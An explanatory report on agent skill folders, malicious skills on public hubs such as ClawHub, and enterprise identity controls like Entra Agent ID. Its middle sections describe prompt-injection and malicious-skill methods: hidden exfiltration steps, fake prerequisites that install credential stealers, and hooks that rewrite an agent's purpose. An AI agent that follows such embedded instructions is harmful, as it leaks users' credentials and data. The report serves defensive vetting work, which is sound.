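# Binding AI agents to enterprise identities and vetting their skills before loading

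## What skills, agent identities and permissions are

An AI agent is an AI model running in software that lets it read files, run commands and call other services, usually at a person's request. An organisation can limit its agents in two main ways. It can give each agent its own account in the company directory, with permissions that determine which systems the agent can reach. It can also control which skills the agent loads. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or preparing an expense report.

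Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025, according to *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026). It published the format as an open standard, which any maker of agents may adopt, on 18 December 2025, according to an update to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified". By February 2026, OpenAI's programming interface accepted folders built around the same file, as Willison (2026) demonstrated in *OpenAI Skills API*. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* now lists twenty agent products that can use skills.

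### What a skill folder contains and how it loads

The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md. Under the rules in Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file opens with a short block of labelled fields, and two of these are compulsory. The name has at most 64 characters and must match the name of the folder. The description has at most 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. Below the block come the instructions, in ordinary prose and in whatever form the author likes. An invented example for an agent that handles staff expenses might look like this:

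```
---
name: expense-summary
description: Totals a month of staff expenses by category.
  Use when someone asks for an expense report.
---

# Expense summary

1. Open the expense file for the month the user names.
2. Run scripts/totals.py on the file.
3. If a cost fits no category, read references/policy.md.
4. Write a one-page summary and show it to the user.
```

The folder would also hold the two files that the instructions mention, a small program in `scripts/` and a document in `references/`. Templates, images and data tables usually go in a third folder, `assets/`. Optional fields at the top cover the licence, the system requirements, extra metadata, and an experimental list of tools that the author wants pre-approved. The format has no field for a signature, and an author or version number appears only if the writer adds it as metadata. The standard comes with a program that checks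 whether the fields are valid and the name follows the rules, but not whether the skill is safe.

An agent may have dozens of skills installed, and reading them all in full for every request would waste most of the space a model has for text. Skills therefore load in three stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. At start-up, the agent's software puts each installed skill's name and description into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes each conversation. This takes up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request seems to match a description, the model loads that skill's whole SKILL.md file, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. Scripts, references and other files load only when the task needs them.

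Anthropic illustrates the sequence with a skill for PDF documents. Claude starts with only the skill's name and description. When a user asks for help with a form, Claude runs a command to read the skill's SKILL.md. That file points to a second file, `forms.md`, which has instructions for filling in forms, and Claude reads it before starting the task. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run the script without first reading the script or the PDF.

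The description of an installed skill is in the model's context in every conversation, even when the skill never loads, so a reviewer has to treat it as an instruction rather than a label. An agent can also run a skill's scripts without reading them, so nobody can rely on the model to notice something wrong in the code. Destefanis and colleagues point out that the model chooses skills probabilistically, by comparing the task with the description, and that no compiler or type checker verifies the choice. A skill can go unused for weeks and then load on an unexpected request.

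Most published skills are for programmers. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) examined some 138,000 SKILL.md files and found that 53.1% dealt with debugging, 51.0% with documentation and 42.2% with testing, with many files in more than one category. At least 14.4% carried explicit marks of AI generation. The true share of AI-generated files is probably higher, since many carry no such mark.

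### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

People often install skills alongside two other kinds of extension. One is the MCP server, a program that offers tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. An agent calls an MCP server and gets an answer back, whereas a skill gives it instructions to read and follow. In the expense example, an MCP server might supply a tool that fetches claims from the accounting system, and the skill would set out when to fetch them and what to do with the result.

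Instead of maintaining an MCP server, a company can also publish a command-line program with a skill that explains how to use it, and so reach every agent that can run commands. *@skills* (2026) found official collections of this kind from AWS (138 skills), Google (92), Elastic, Cloudflare, Stripe and others. An MCP server can authenticate callers and refuse them access, but a skill that drives a command-line program works through whatever login that program already has on the machine.

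Anthropic's *Plugins reference* defines a plugin as a self-contained directory of components, which can include skills, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments). Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, installs and loads these components as one unit. OpenAI has a similar format for ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, but allows hooks only in plugins that a user installs by hand in the Codex desktop program. Someone who installs a plugin for one skill may therefore also install code that runs whether or not the model selects that skill, and a review of SKILL.md alone would miss that code.

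### How large the public hubs are

Anyone can publish a skill on a public hub or install one from it. One such hub, ClawHub, serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) report that ClawHub had 33,399 skills on 20 March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) later crawled 85,130 for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*.

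Other hubs are far larger. The web company Vercel (2026) announced on 5 October that its hub, skills.sh, had reached one million skills in seven months, with nearly 280 million installs. An undated counter on Vercel's directory page shows 1,522,971 skills. A third hub, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files.

Counting skill files overstates how many different skills exist. In July 2026, Destefanis and colleagues found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in public GitHub repositories, but only 1,877,981 distinct texts. Developers mostly reuse skills by copying the folder, and a copy has no link to the original, so it doesn't receive later corrections. The GitHub count is a lower bound because the search excluded private repositories and missed inactive ones.

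Use is much more concentrated than supply. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), an article on Vercel's own market report, says that the 375 most popular skills account for 62% of installs on skills.sh and that nearly half of all skills have been installed exactly once. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Stars are weak evidence that anyone has inspected a skill, but these figures suggest that an organisation cannot count on earlier users to have found the faults in an obscure one. They also suggest that the skills its staff want may be few enough to review.

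### How an agent gets permission to read a file

Suppose that a manager asks the expense agent for October's total. The agent needs one file, `expenses-october.csv`, from the finance department's document store.

The company's administrators have already created an account for the agent in the directory, the database that records an organisation's people, devices and programs and what each may use. This account is the agent's identity. When the agent starts work, its software presents a credential, such as a certificate, to the directory's sign-in service. The service authenticates the agent by checking that the credential belongs to the account. It then issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies the account and lists what the agent may do.

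The agent sends the token with its request for the file. The document store checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, then checks whether the account may read the file. This second check is called authorisation. If the account has permission, the store returns the file. Otherwise it rejects the request, however the agent words it.

Least privilege is the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs. Here the agent needs to read the expenses folder, but not to change anything in it or to access payroll. An administrator in a hurry might instead give the agent access to the whole finance store. Nobody would normally notice, because the agent would still read the same file and produce the same total. The extra access matters only when something directs the agent to other data.

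Several companies sell directory services with accounts made for agents. One is Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which controls agents' access and logs what they do. It supports OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing tokens, and works with agents built on other companies' platforms. When each agent has its own account, an investigator can tell the expense agent's requests from those of the manager who uses it.

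This system has two limits. First, a token matters only to services that require one. The operating system controls which local files and programs the agent may use, and an agent on an employee's laptop often runs under that employee's own login. Second, the document store checks the caller but not the reason for the call, so it can't distinguish a request that began with the manager's question from one that began with a hostile line in a skill.

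### How a loaded skill can do harm

An agent follows a skill's instructions and runs its scripts with the access the agent already has. Loading the skill does not create a new account or start a new sign-in. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that browsers confine their extensions to a restricted space, but a skill's code has no such confinement by default. Anthropic's guide for administrators, *Skills for enterprise*, rates bundled scripts a high concern because they "run with full environment access". It gives the same rating to instructions that mention MCP tools, because these tools let a skill use connections that someone else set up for another purpose.

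Many skills need access. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve sensitive abilities, including running commands, using credentials and deleting things, and found at least one sign in 85.06%. The test was loose, since a web address could count as a sign of network access. Skill authors seldom declare what their skills need. Of 153,986 matches, only 450 came from declared fields, and the rest came from patterns in the text. Reviewers therefore generally have to read a skill's contents to work out what it will use.

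Yang and colleagues distinguish two channels through which an attacker can do harm. In the code channel, the attacker hides the harmful behaviour in a script. The program `totals.py` in the expense skill could add up the expenses correctly but also search the computer for passwords and send them to the attacker. In the instruction channel, the attacker puts the harmful behaviour in the text that the agent reads and follows. Their example is a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. This attack needs no script, so a virus scanner that looks for malicious programs would find nothing.

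Banning scripts would remove only part of the danger. Liu and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills and found security weaknesses even in some without any code. The odds of a weakness were 2.12 times as high in skills with scripts as in skills with instructions alone. They counted careless work as well as deliberate attacks, so the ratio does not measure malice.

The instruction channel is closely related to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions where an agent will read and follow them, such as in a web page, an email or a document. Prompt injection works because a model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and does not reliably distinguish them. An attacker can do this more easily with a malicious skill, because the agent loads a skill in order to follow its instructions.

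### What each control can limit

An agent's identity and permissions limit what it can reach. Vetting, the review of a skill before any agent may load it, limits which instructions and code the agent loads. Neither can replace the other, as two variations on the expense example show.

In the first, an attacker has added a fifth step to the skill that tells the agent to upload the expense file to an outside address for checking. Least privilege keeps the agent from reading the payroll records, but it is allowed to read the expense file, so the document store will return it. Unless the company also restricts where the agent can send data, the upload will succeed. A reviewer who read SKILL.md beforehand could have seen the step and rejected the skill.

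In the second case, the skill is harmless and has passed review, but an employee has typed a hostile instruction into the comment field of an expense claim. The agent reads it in the October file, long after the review. If the agent obeys, the damage depends on its permissions. The instruction could expose a single folder if the agent's account can read only that folder, or the whole finance store if the account can administer it. The reviewer could not have determined this from the skill because, as Xiong and Zhang observe, the same text can carry different capabilities in different installations.

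The timing of the review also matters. Liu and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what skills do. Users typically accept a skill as a whole without examining what it can do, and the skill can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Prompts during use are a poor remedy, because people who see many of them get tired and approve them without reading.

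## What harmful skills in public hubs have done

Until early 2026, most of the evidence that skills could do serious harm came from demonstrations. Liu and colleagues describe one from December 2025, in which security researchers at Cato CTRL built an image-conversion skill that silently downloaded and ran ransomware. By February 2026, criminals were publishing harmful skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) credits the OpenSourceMalware team with documenting the first coordinated malware campaign to use skills, which involved more than 30 of them.

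### The ClawHavoc campaign

Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi (2026) used an OpenClaw agent called Alex to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. He found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Koi sells tools for controlling this kind of software, so it benefits from alarm about malicious skills, but it published the names of all 341.

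The campaign's skills looked like ordinary, well-documented tools. The attackers used a "Prerequisites" section to tell users to install a helper program first. For Windows, they supplied a keystroke logger in a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners cannot see inside. They told Mac users to paste a script into the Terminal, and the script fetched Atomic Stealer, which criminals sell as a service for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies saved passwords, browser data, documents, the keys used to log in to other computers, and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

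The malware was outside the skill folder, so a scan of the folder could find only a link and the instructions for following it. A person did not always have to follow those instructions. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalSkillBench* that an agent may treat them as normal guidance for its task and install the malware on its own.

The attackers aimed mainly at people with cryptocurrency. Koi counted 111 skills for managing or tracking it and 34 for trading on the betting site Polymarket. Another 57 offered help with YouTube videos, and 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own command-line program. For a company, the most worrying group may be the 17 that claimed to connect to Google Workspace, since an employee could want one for work.

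Six of the 341 skills used other methods. Two contained a working Polymarket search tool with one malicious line of code hidden among hundreds of harmless ones. Whenever someone ran a search, that line gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another was presented as a weather tool, but it read the agent's settings file, where OpenClaw keeps credentials, and sent the contents to an outside address. The remaining three used a fake authentication program.

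Koi gave ClawHub's security team the full list for removal. On 5 February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, of the security company Snyk, reported that 8 of the 76 malicious skills they had confirmed were still available on the hub. Four of the eight had names on Koi's list. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, including some that claimed to be security scanners. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March the hub was checking skills with its own scanner and with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs.

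Removing a skill from the hub did not remove the copies people had already made. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later found copies of `clawhub1`, one of the skills with a misspelled name, in a developer's repository. It is unclear how many people lost data or money to ClawHavoc, because Koi counted skills rather than victims.

### Vulnerable and risky skills

Published statistics on harmful skills often mix three kinds. A malicious skill is meant to harm whoever installs it. A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit. A risky skill has an honest purpose but does something that could cause damage. A company should reject a malicious skill, but it might repair a vulnerable one or accept a risky one with restrictions.

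The most widely quoted figure combines attacks, mistakes and merely dangerous patterns. Liu and colleagues surveyed 31,132 skills that they collected in December 2025 and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of them. They state that their method cannot reliably tell attacks from the other two. A skill could be counted just for failing to specify an exact version of a required package. The rate was 67.4% among skills for security testing, partly because such tools legitimately contain the techniques that the scanner looks for.

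The same survey found high-severity patterns in 5.2% of skills, which it describes as strongly suggesting malicious intent. But it assigned severity to each type of pattern in advance and did not judge the intent behind each skill. On the other hand, it had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, some possibly because they were malicious.

Carelessness with passwords and access keys is much better documented. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on SkillsMP. They searched the text and code for credentials, ran the suspicious skills with fake credentials, and reviewed the results by hand. Of the 520 skills that exposed credentials, 437 were vulnerable and 83 were malicious.

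Programmers often print a value to the screen to check that their code works, and sometimes that value is a password or key. This mistake accounted for 73.5% of the issues in the vulnerable skills. It does more damage in a skill than in an ordinary program because an agent's software puts whatever a script prints into the model's context, so someone may later be able to obtain the key by asking the agent for it. Other developers wrote secrets directly into the code. Chen and colleagues found these secrets in more than 50 independent copies even after the developers had removed them from the original repositories.

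A skill can be risky without evident malice. One skill for Moltbook, a website for AI agents, has the agent check the site every few hours and download any new instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the site's operator could use this to take over the agents of 1.5 million users. Reviewing the installed skill would not reveal what instructions the agent will download later.

Skills also rely on other skills and on software packages, often without declaring them. Jia and colleagues traced these dependencies across 1.43 million skills. Of the packages involved, 71.87% of those in npm and 73.33% of those in PyPI, the main public stores of JavaScript and Python packages, came in through a reused skill and were not mentioned in the first skill. Between 60% and 78% of the dependencies on other skills that raised a security concern were also indirect. A reviewer who reads only a skill's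 own folder can therefore miss risks in the other skills it uses.

### How many skills are malicious

To tell attacks from mistakes, researchers have to look at what a skill does and judge why it does it. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the hubs SkillsMP and skills.rest in January 2026. They searched these for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake credentials and recorded its use of files and the network. Two researchers then examined the 762 that had triggered an alert and confirmed 157 as malicious.

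The researchers call their count of 157 a lower bound. When they checked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed, which would imply roughly 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60-second test. A dormant trigger does not prove an attack, but the test could not rule one out in these cases.

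Wang and colleagues searched more widely but relied on manual review to confirm which skills were malicious. Their detector flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven public hubs, and they confirmed 400. The hubs had not yet confirmed those findings when they published the paper.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports a mid-2026 scan of 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. Two of its authors reviewed 359 flagged skills and sorted them by how openly each showed its purpose. They judged 49 to be overtly malicious, some with words such as "stealer" in the title, and 82 to be malicious but disguised. Another 80 were offensive or dual-use tools, such as those for authorised penetration tests, and 27 were false alarms. The reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121, about a third of those they reviewed.

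The table compares the counts of malicious skills. The shares are simple divisions of the published figures.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 ever hosted on ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 sampled from SkillsMP | 83 | 0.49% |
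| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven hubs | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 from two hubs | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 from three hubs | 131 | 0.10% |

Much of the difference comes from where and when each team looked. Koi audited ClawHub in the middle of an attack. When Etteib and colleagues scanned 30,228 skills there months later, they confirmed only 48 as malicious, or 0.16%. By then, ClawHub had grown and begun scanning skills. Their method was also stricter, with a threshold set to avoid false alarms, and it focused on instructions rather than scripts, which it largely left aside.

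Counts of malicious skills also depend on the standard of proof and how duplicates are handled. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a critical issue in 534 ClawHub skills but counted as malicious only the 76 they had confirmed by hand, and they had not had time to review everything their scanner flagged. They counted a malicious skill again when someone republished it under another name, whereas Wang and colleagues removed duplicates first.

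Some numbers have also changed meaning as later authors repeated them. Wang and colleagues cite the Snyk report for 1,467 "malicious payloads" on ClawHub, but in the report that is the number of skills with an issue of any severity, most of which are not attacks. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the technology company Cisco as saying that ClawHavoc's 800-odd skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. That would be true of a hub with about 4,000 skills, but Koi reached its count of 824 when the hub had more than 10,700. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, repeats another early figure, from Bitdefender, of about 17% of the OpenClaw skills analysed.

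Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* had confirmed as malicious, asking whether each author intended harm and whether the skill could cause damage. They judged only 95 to be malicious and 34 to be benign. The other 28 were risky or suspicious, meaning that the intent was unclear. *Do Not Mention This to the User* had treated the hubs' removal of all 157 as independent support for its labels. But a hub may sensibly remove a skill that only looks dangerous, so removal is weak evidence of malice.

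Even the lower rates matter for an organisation. At 0.27%, someone who installed 100 skills at random would have about a 23% chance of getting at least one malicious one. People do not choose at random, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. They still advise against treating popularity as a sign of safety, because attackers can inflate download counts and several malicious skills had many downloads before their removal.

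### What the attackers were after

Most of the harmful skills that researchers have found steal credentials or install malware. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 82 disguised skills, of which 35 mainly stole credentials and other secrets and 34 installed malware. Four disabled safety controls, four intercepted users' conversations, three gave an outsider remote access, and two planted hidden instructions.

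Some harmful skills were disguised as tools that an office might use. One was presented as a tool for preparing software for release that would upload configuration files to "team shared storage". It uploaded every file in the project that was likely to hold a password or key, without asking for confirmation. Another skill, for analysing shares, sent all its requests through a server that the attacker controlled, so the attacker could read the requests and alter the replies without touching any file on the user's computer. This required only one line of configuration and no suspicious command.

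The harmful part of a skill is usually in the text that the agent reads. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, 84.2% of the harmful or suspicious elements in the 157 skills were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in script files. Many of the SKILL.md elements were commands to download and run outside code, so a review of only the scripts would have missed them.

The known attacks come from few people and closely resemble one another. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.6% delivered malware, nearly all through a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection. After removing duplicates, Yang and colleagues were left with only 193 skills and confirmed 148 of them as malicious. Similarly, one attacker who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 skills from the other two hubs.

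This narrowness comes partly from how Guo and colleagues built their collection. They started with skills that security companies had already exposed, then added others from the same accounts, which favours large campaigns over isolated attacks. Even so, 12 of the 703 skills attacked the agent itself. One added a hook that made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's statement of its own purpose and told it to collect other agents' system prompts.

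An enterprise vetting pipeline that misses fake prerequisites or credential theft would miss most of the attacks on record. Blocking accounts and web addresses from known campaigns would also stop many copies with little effort. But the percentages describe what a few attackers chose to publish, and they could change as soon as those attackers changed their method. They are also weak evidence about attacks that target a particular company, because the surveys did not cover skills that people share privately or use only inside an organisation.

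Attacks that are rare in public hubs may still be easy to build. Guo and colleagues used a language model to write malicious skills for 108 combinations of channel, behaviour and hiding place, and tested each skill with a real agent in an isolated environment. They obtained at least one verified skill for every combination. The success rate was 94.5% for attacks through code and 75.8% for attacks through instructions, though the second figure includes cases where the agent recognised the attack and refused.

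## Registering an agent and naming its owner

An agent's account limits what a harmful skill can reach, so an organisation has to decide which account each agent will use. It is easiest to lend the agent an employee's login or let it share an account with other programs, but it is then hard to tell afterwards what the agent did, or to block the agent without also blocking the employee or the other programs.

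### Four kinds of identity

An agent that uses an employee's login needs no setup and can access only what the employee can. But when it opens the October expenses, the document store records the employee's name, as if the employee had opened the file. Blocking the login to stop the agent also locks out the employee.

A shared service account belongs to no particular person. Several programs sign in to it, often with the same stored password or key, and administrators have only one account to set up. Microsoft uses a version of this in Foundry, its platform for building agents, where all unpublished agents in a project share an identity. The logs then show which project made a request but not which agent. When a developer publishes an agent, Foundry gives it its own identity. The old permissions do not carry over, so an administrator has to grant the new identity the permissions the agent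 needs.

A workload identity belongs to a running program. The platform that runs the program confirms its identity, so nobody needs to store a password. This works well when each agent runs as a separate program, but if one program hosts twenty agents, they all look the same in the logs.

A dedicated agent identity belongs to one agent, and the directory labels it as an agent. The agent can still work on a person's behalf. According to Microsoft, the token then names that person as its subject and the agent as the actor, so a service can record both.

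| Identity | What the logs show | What the company can revoke alone |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | The employee, whoever made the request | Nothing smaller than the employee's whole account |
| Shared service account | The account, but not which program used it | The account, which stops every program that uses it |
| Workload identity | The program, but not which agent inside it | The program, with all the agents it hosts |
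| Dedicated agent identity | The agent, and the user if there is one | The single agent |

Dedicated identities take more work, because someone has to create each one, be responsible for it and eventually retire it. That work is worth doing for an agent that regularly handles company data. A shared identity is easier to defend for experiments that use only test data.

An agent with a dedicated identity can still be hard to identify in some logs. Entra's sign-in log has a filter for agents, but its audit log, which records changes to the directory, does not separate them from other accounts. Microsoft says an agent appears there as an application, or can appear as an ordinary user if it has a user account. An investigator has to look up the account's ID to find out whether it belongs to an agent.

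### How Entra Agent ID registers an agent

Suppose that a company wants a separate expense agent for each of its London, Paris and Madrid offices. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, the three agents would share one template but have separate identities:

```
Blueprint: Expense agent            holds the credentials
└─ Blueprint principal              the blueprint's entry in this company
   ├─ Agent identity: London        own permissions, no credentials
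   ├─ Agent identity: Paris         own permissions, no credentials
   │  └─ Agent user: Paris          optional user account
   └─ Agent identity: Madrid        own permissions, no credentials
```

The blueprint is the template that holds the name of this type of agent, its publisher, its sign-in settings and the credentials that prove its identity to Entra. According to Microsoft, a blueprint can only create and remove agent identities in the directory itself.

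The blueprint principal represents the blueprint within one organisation's directory, which Microsoft calls a tenant. When a company buys an agent, the blueprint stays in the supplier's tenant, and the customer's tenant contains only a principal. The principal appears in the audit log whenever the blueprint creates an agent, and the customer can delete the principal to remove the blueprint from its tenant.

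The agent identity is the account an individual agent uses. It has its own ID and permissions, and it works only in the tenant where the blueprint created it. It has no password, key or certificate. Compass Security tried to add a credential directly to an agent identity and could not.

Some systems accept only user accounts, so an agent can also have an agent user, a second account paired with its identity. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) describes agents that join Teams and Outlook through such accounts and appear in the organisation chart.

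Because an agent identity has no credentials, the blueprint has to obtain its tokens. When the London agent needs a file, four things happen:

1. The software that hosts the agent presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies the London agent.
2. Entra checks the credential and issues an exchange token for that agent only.
3. The host presents the exchange token, in place of a password, and asks for an access token for the document store.
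4. The document store checks the access token and the London agent's permissions, then returns or refuses the file.

When an agent acts for a signed-in employee, the host also sends the employee's token, and the agent gets access on that person's behalf. An agent user requires one more exchange, in which the host proves the agent's identity before requesting a token for the paired account.

The first step is only as secure as the blueprint's credential. A client secret, which is a stored password for software, is the simplest kind, but someone has to protect it and replace it regularly. A certificate is stronger but also needs renewing. The blueprint can instead use a managed identity, Azure's form of workload identity, so that nobody has to store a secret. Microsoft recommends this for production, and its *Agent OAuth flows* warns against client secrets there. The managed identity only authenticates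 the blueprint, so the agent identity is still the account that needs permission to read the file.

Until November 2026, only administrators and people with a special developer role could create blueprints. Microsoft then began to let ordinary users create them unless an administrator turns the option off. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, called it "absolutely not OK" to enable this by default. A new blueprint gives its agents no access until someone consents to the permissions, but it is one more object for administrators to track. Turning the option off later does not remove the blueprints that users have already made (Agder in the cloud, *Hooray! Your users are about to become agent architects!*, 2026). A company that stops its staff from registering applications has to change this setting separately.

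### Other identity systems and NIST's work

Amazon Web Services has a comparable service called AgentCore Identity. It gives each agent a workload identity in a directory of agents, and it can issue a token that covers both the agent and the user. It also stores the tokens and keys an agent needs for outside services in a vault, so developers do not have to put them in the agent's code. Staff can keep signing in through the company's existing provider, such as Entra or Okta.

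SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity that predates AI agents. Each program receives a name formatted like a web address and a short-lived certificate or token that proves it. Before issuing the proof, a server checks facts about the program and the machine it runs on, so the program doesn't need to start with a secret. Google Cloud uses SPIFFE names for agents on its agent platform.

Unlike agents in Entra, agents that use SPIFFE do not depend on a shared template's credential. The most sensitive point is instead the issuing server, because an attacker who takes it over can create a valid identity for any program it serves. SPIFFE covers only proof of identity, so a company that uses it needs its own record of who is responsible for each agent.

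In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and took comments until April. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, could apply to agents, but it set no requirements that an auditor could test an agent against.

### Owners, sponsors and expiry

Entra separates technical control of an agent from responsibility for it. An owner can change the agent's settings, and the owner of a blueprint can change its credentials. A sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. For the London expense agent, the owner might be a developer and the sponsor the finance manager. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for every new blueprint and agent identity but does not require an owner.

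A sponsor can disable an agent or delete it in a way that others can reverse. A change to Microsoft's documentation, recorded in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), clarifies that only an owner or an administrator, not the sponsor, can turn the agent back on. This division is sensible because a finance manager who sees something wrong can stop the agent immediately, and undoing a mistaken shutdown takes only a call to the IT department.

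An agent may have a named sponsor but nobody paying attention to it. If a user creates an agent without choosing a sponsor, Entra normally names that user, who may not know what the role involves. A group can also be the sponsor, which helps when one member leaves, but each member may assume that another is watching the agent.

Sources disagree about what happens when a sponsor leaves the company. Microsoft says Entra automatically passes the role to the sponsor's manager. The consultancy Simform warns that this depends on a workflow the company must configure, and advises checking that the directory lists a manager for each sponsor. A company should test the handover with a trial account before relying on it.

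An agent's access can expire even if its identity does not. Administrators can grant permissions through access packages, which are bundles of access with an end date. The sponsor receives a notice before that date and can request an extension, which needs new approval, or let the access lapse. Permissions that an administrator grants directly don't go through this renewal.

If the Paris agent has a user account, that account stays in the directory after an administrator deletes the agent or its blueprint. Nobody can sign in with it, but Entra does not show it as disabled or deleted, so an administrator has to find it and remove it by hand.

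### Finding agents that nobody registered

Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its inventory of agents, since the product's launch in May. Entra Agent ID provides the agents' identities. The 50 million figure counts registrations, so it does not show how many agents are in use or have an attentive sponsor.

Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that in the spring of 2026, a little over half of the security company's customer tenants used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. With that many, administrators cannot rely on memory to know what each agent does.

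Microsoft is also extending the inventory to agents on other companies' platforms. An administrator connects a platform once, and Agent 365 imports its agents without changes to their code. The agents also receive Entra identities. The platforms include Amazon's AgentCore, Google's Vertex AI, Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI and ServiceNow. The feature is still in preview and works differently on each platform, and Microsoft expects to complete the rollout in December.

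An agent with an Entra identity may still use other credentials. If a Salesforce agent has a separate key for a database, disabling its Entra identity will not cancel that key. The registration should therefore list the agent's other credentials and who can revoke them.

Importing agents from known platforms will not reveal agents that employees have installed on their laptops. Microsoft is testing a feature for these agents in Intune, its device management software. According to *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026), Intune marks a device with an unapproved agent as noncompliant, and Entra then blocks the device from accessing company data. The feature covers only company-managed devices. Blocking a device also affects the employee's other work on it, so staff need a quick way to get useful agents approved.

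Disabling all agent identities could make agents harder to find. Microsoft warns that teams may respond by running their agents under ordinary application accounts, which reveal less about what is using them.

### Whoever controls a blueprint controls its agents

The blueprint's credential works for every agent under it, even if each agent has a separate identity. Someone who steals the expense blueprint's credential, or who can add a new one, can obtain tokens for the London, Paris and Madrid agents and use all their permissions. The document store would record each request as coming from the agent whose token was used.

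Compass Security investigated who has this control. It tried 14 actions, such as adding a credential or an owner, with six administrative roles, the owner and sponsor positions, and 24 permissions that a program can hold. Of roughly 460 tests, 60 succeeded. The low share is not very reassuring, since there was no good reason to expect many of the combinations to work, and an attacker needs only one working combination.

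A blueprint's owners could perform every action that Compass Security tried against it, as could anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. A program with the permission `AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All` could do the same. The permission `AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All` was enough to add credentials. Sponsors had almost no technical control and could only add other sponsors.

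In Compass Security's tests, the Cloud Application Administrator role could not control the agent objects, although Microsoft's guide lists it among the roles that can manage agent identities. The guide may refer to actions that the tests did not cover, or Microsoft may have changed the product. The research took about two weeks and covered a system that was changing quickly, so a company should check the roles in its own tenant.

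In February 2026, Silverfort found that people with the Agent ID Administrator role could also take over the accounts of ordinary applications, including highly privileged ones. Entra builds agent identities on the same kind of object as application accounts, and Silverfort suspects that the role's limits did not fully separate the two. Microsoft finished fixing the fault on 9 April. The role still covers agents across the whole organisation, because Entra has no way to restrict it to one department's agents.

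A supplier's blueprint carries a further risk because its credential is in the supplier's tenant, where the customer cannot replace it or see who has access to it. An attacker who steals the credential can act through the agents of every customer that has approved the blueprint, within the permissions each customer granted. Compass Security advises checking the publisher, the requested permissions and the business purpose before approving a blueprint.

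It also found that a blueprint could always create new agents in a customer's tenant, even when the tenant showed no such permission. Microsoft has since moved to close this gap by requiring an administrator to grant the permission explicitly from 4 November (Nair, 2026, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*).

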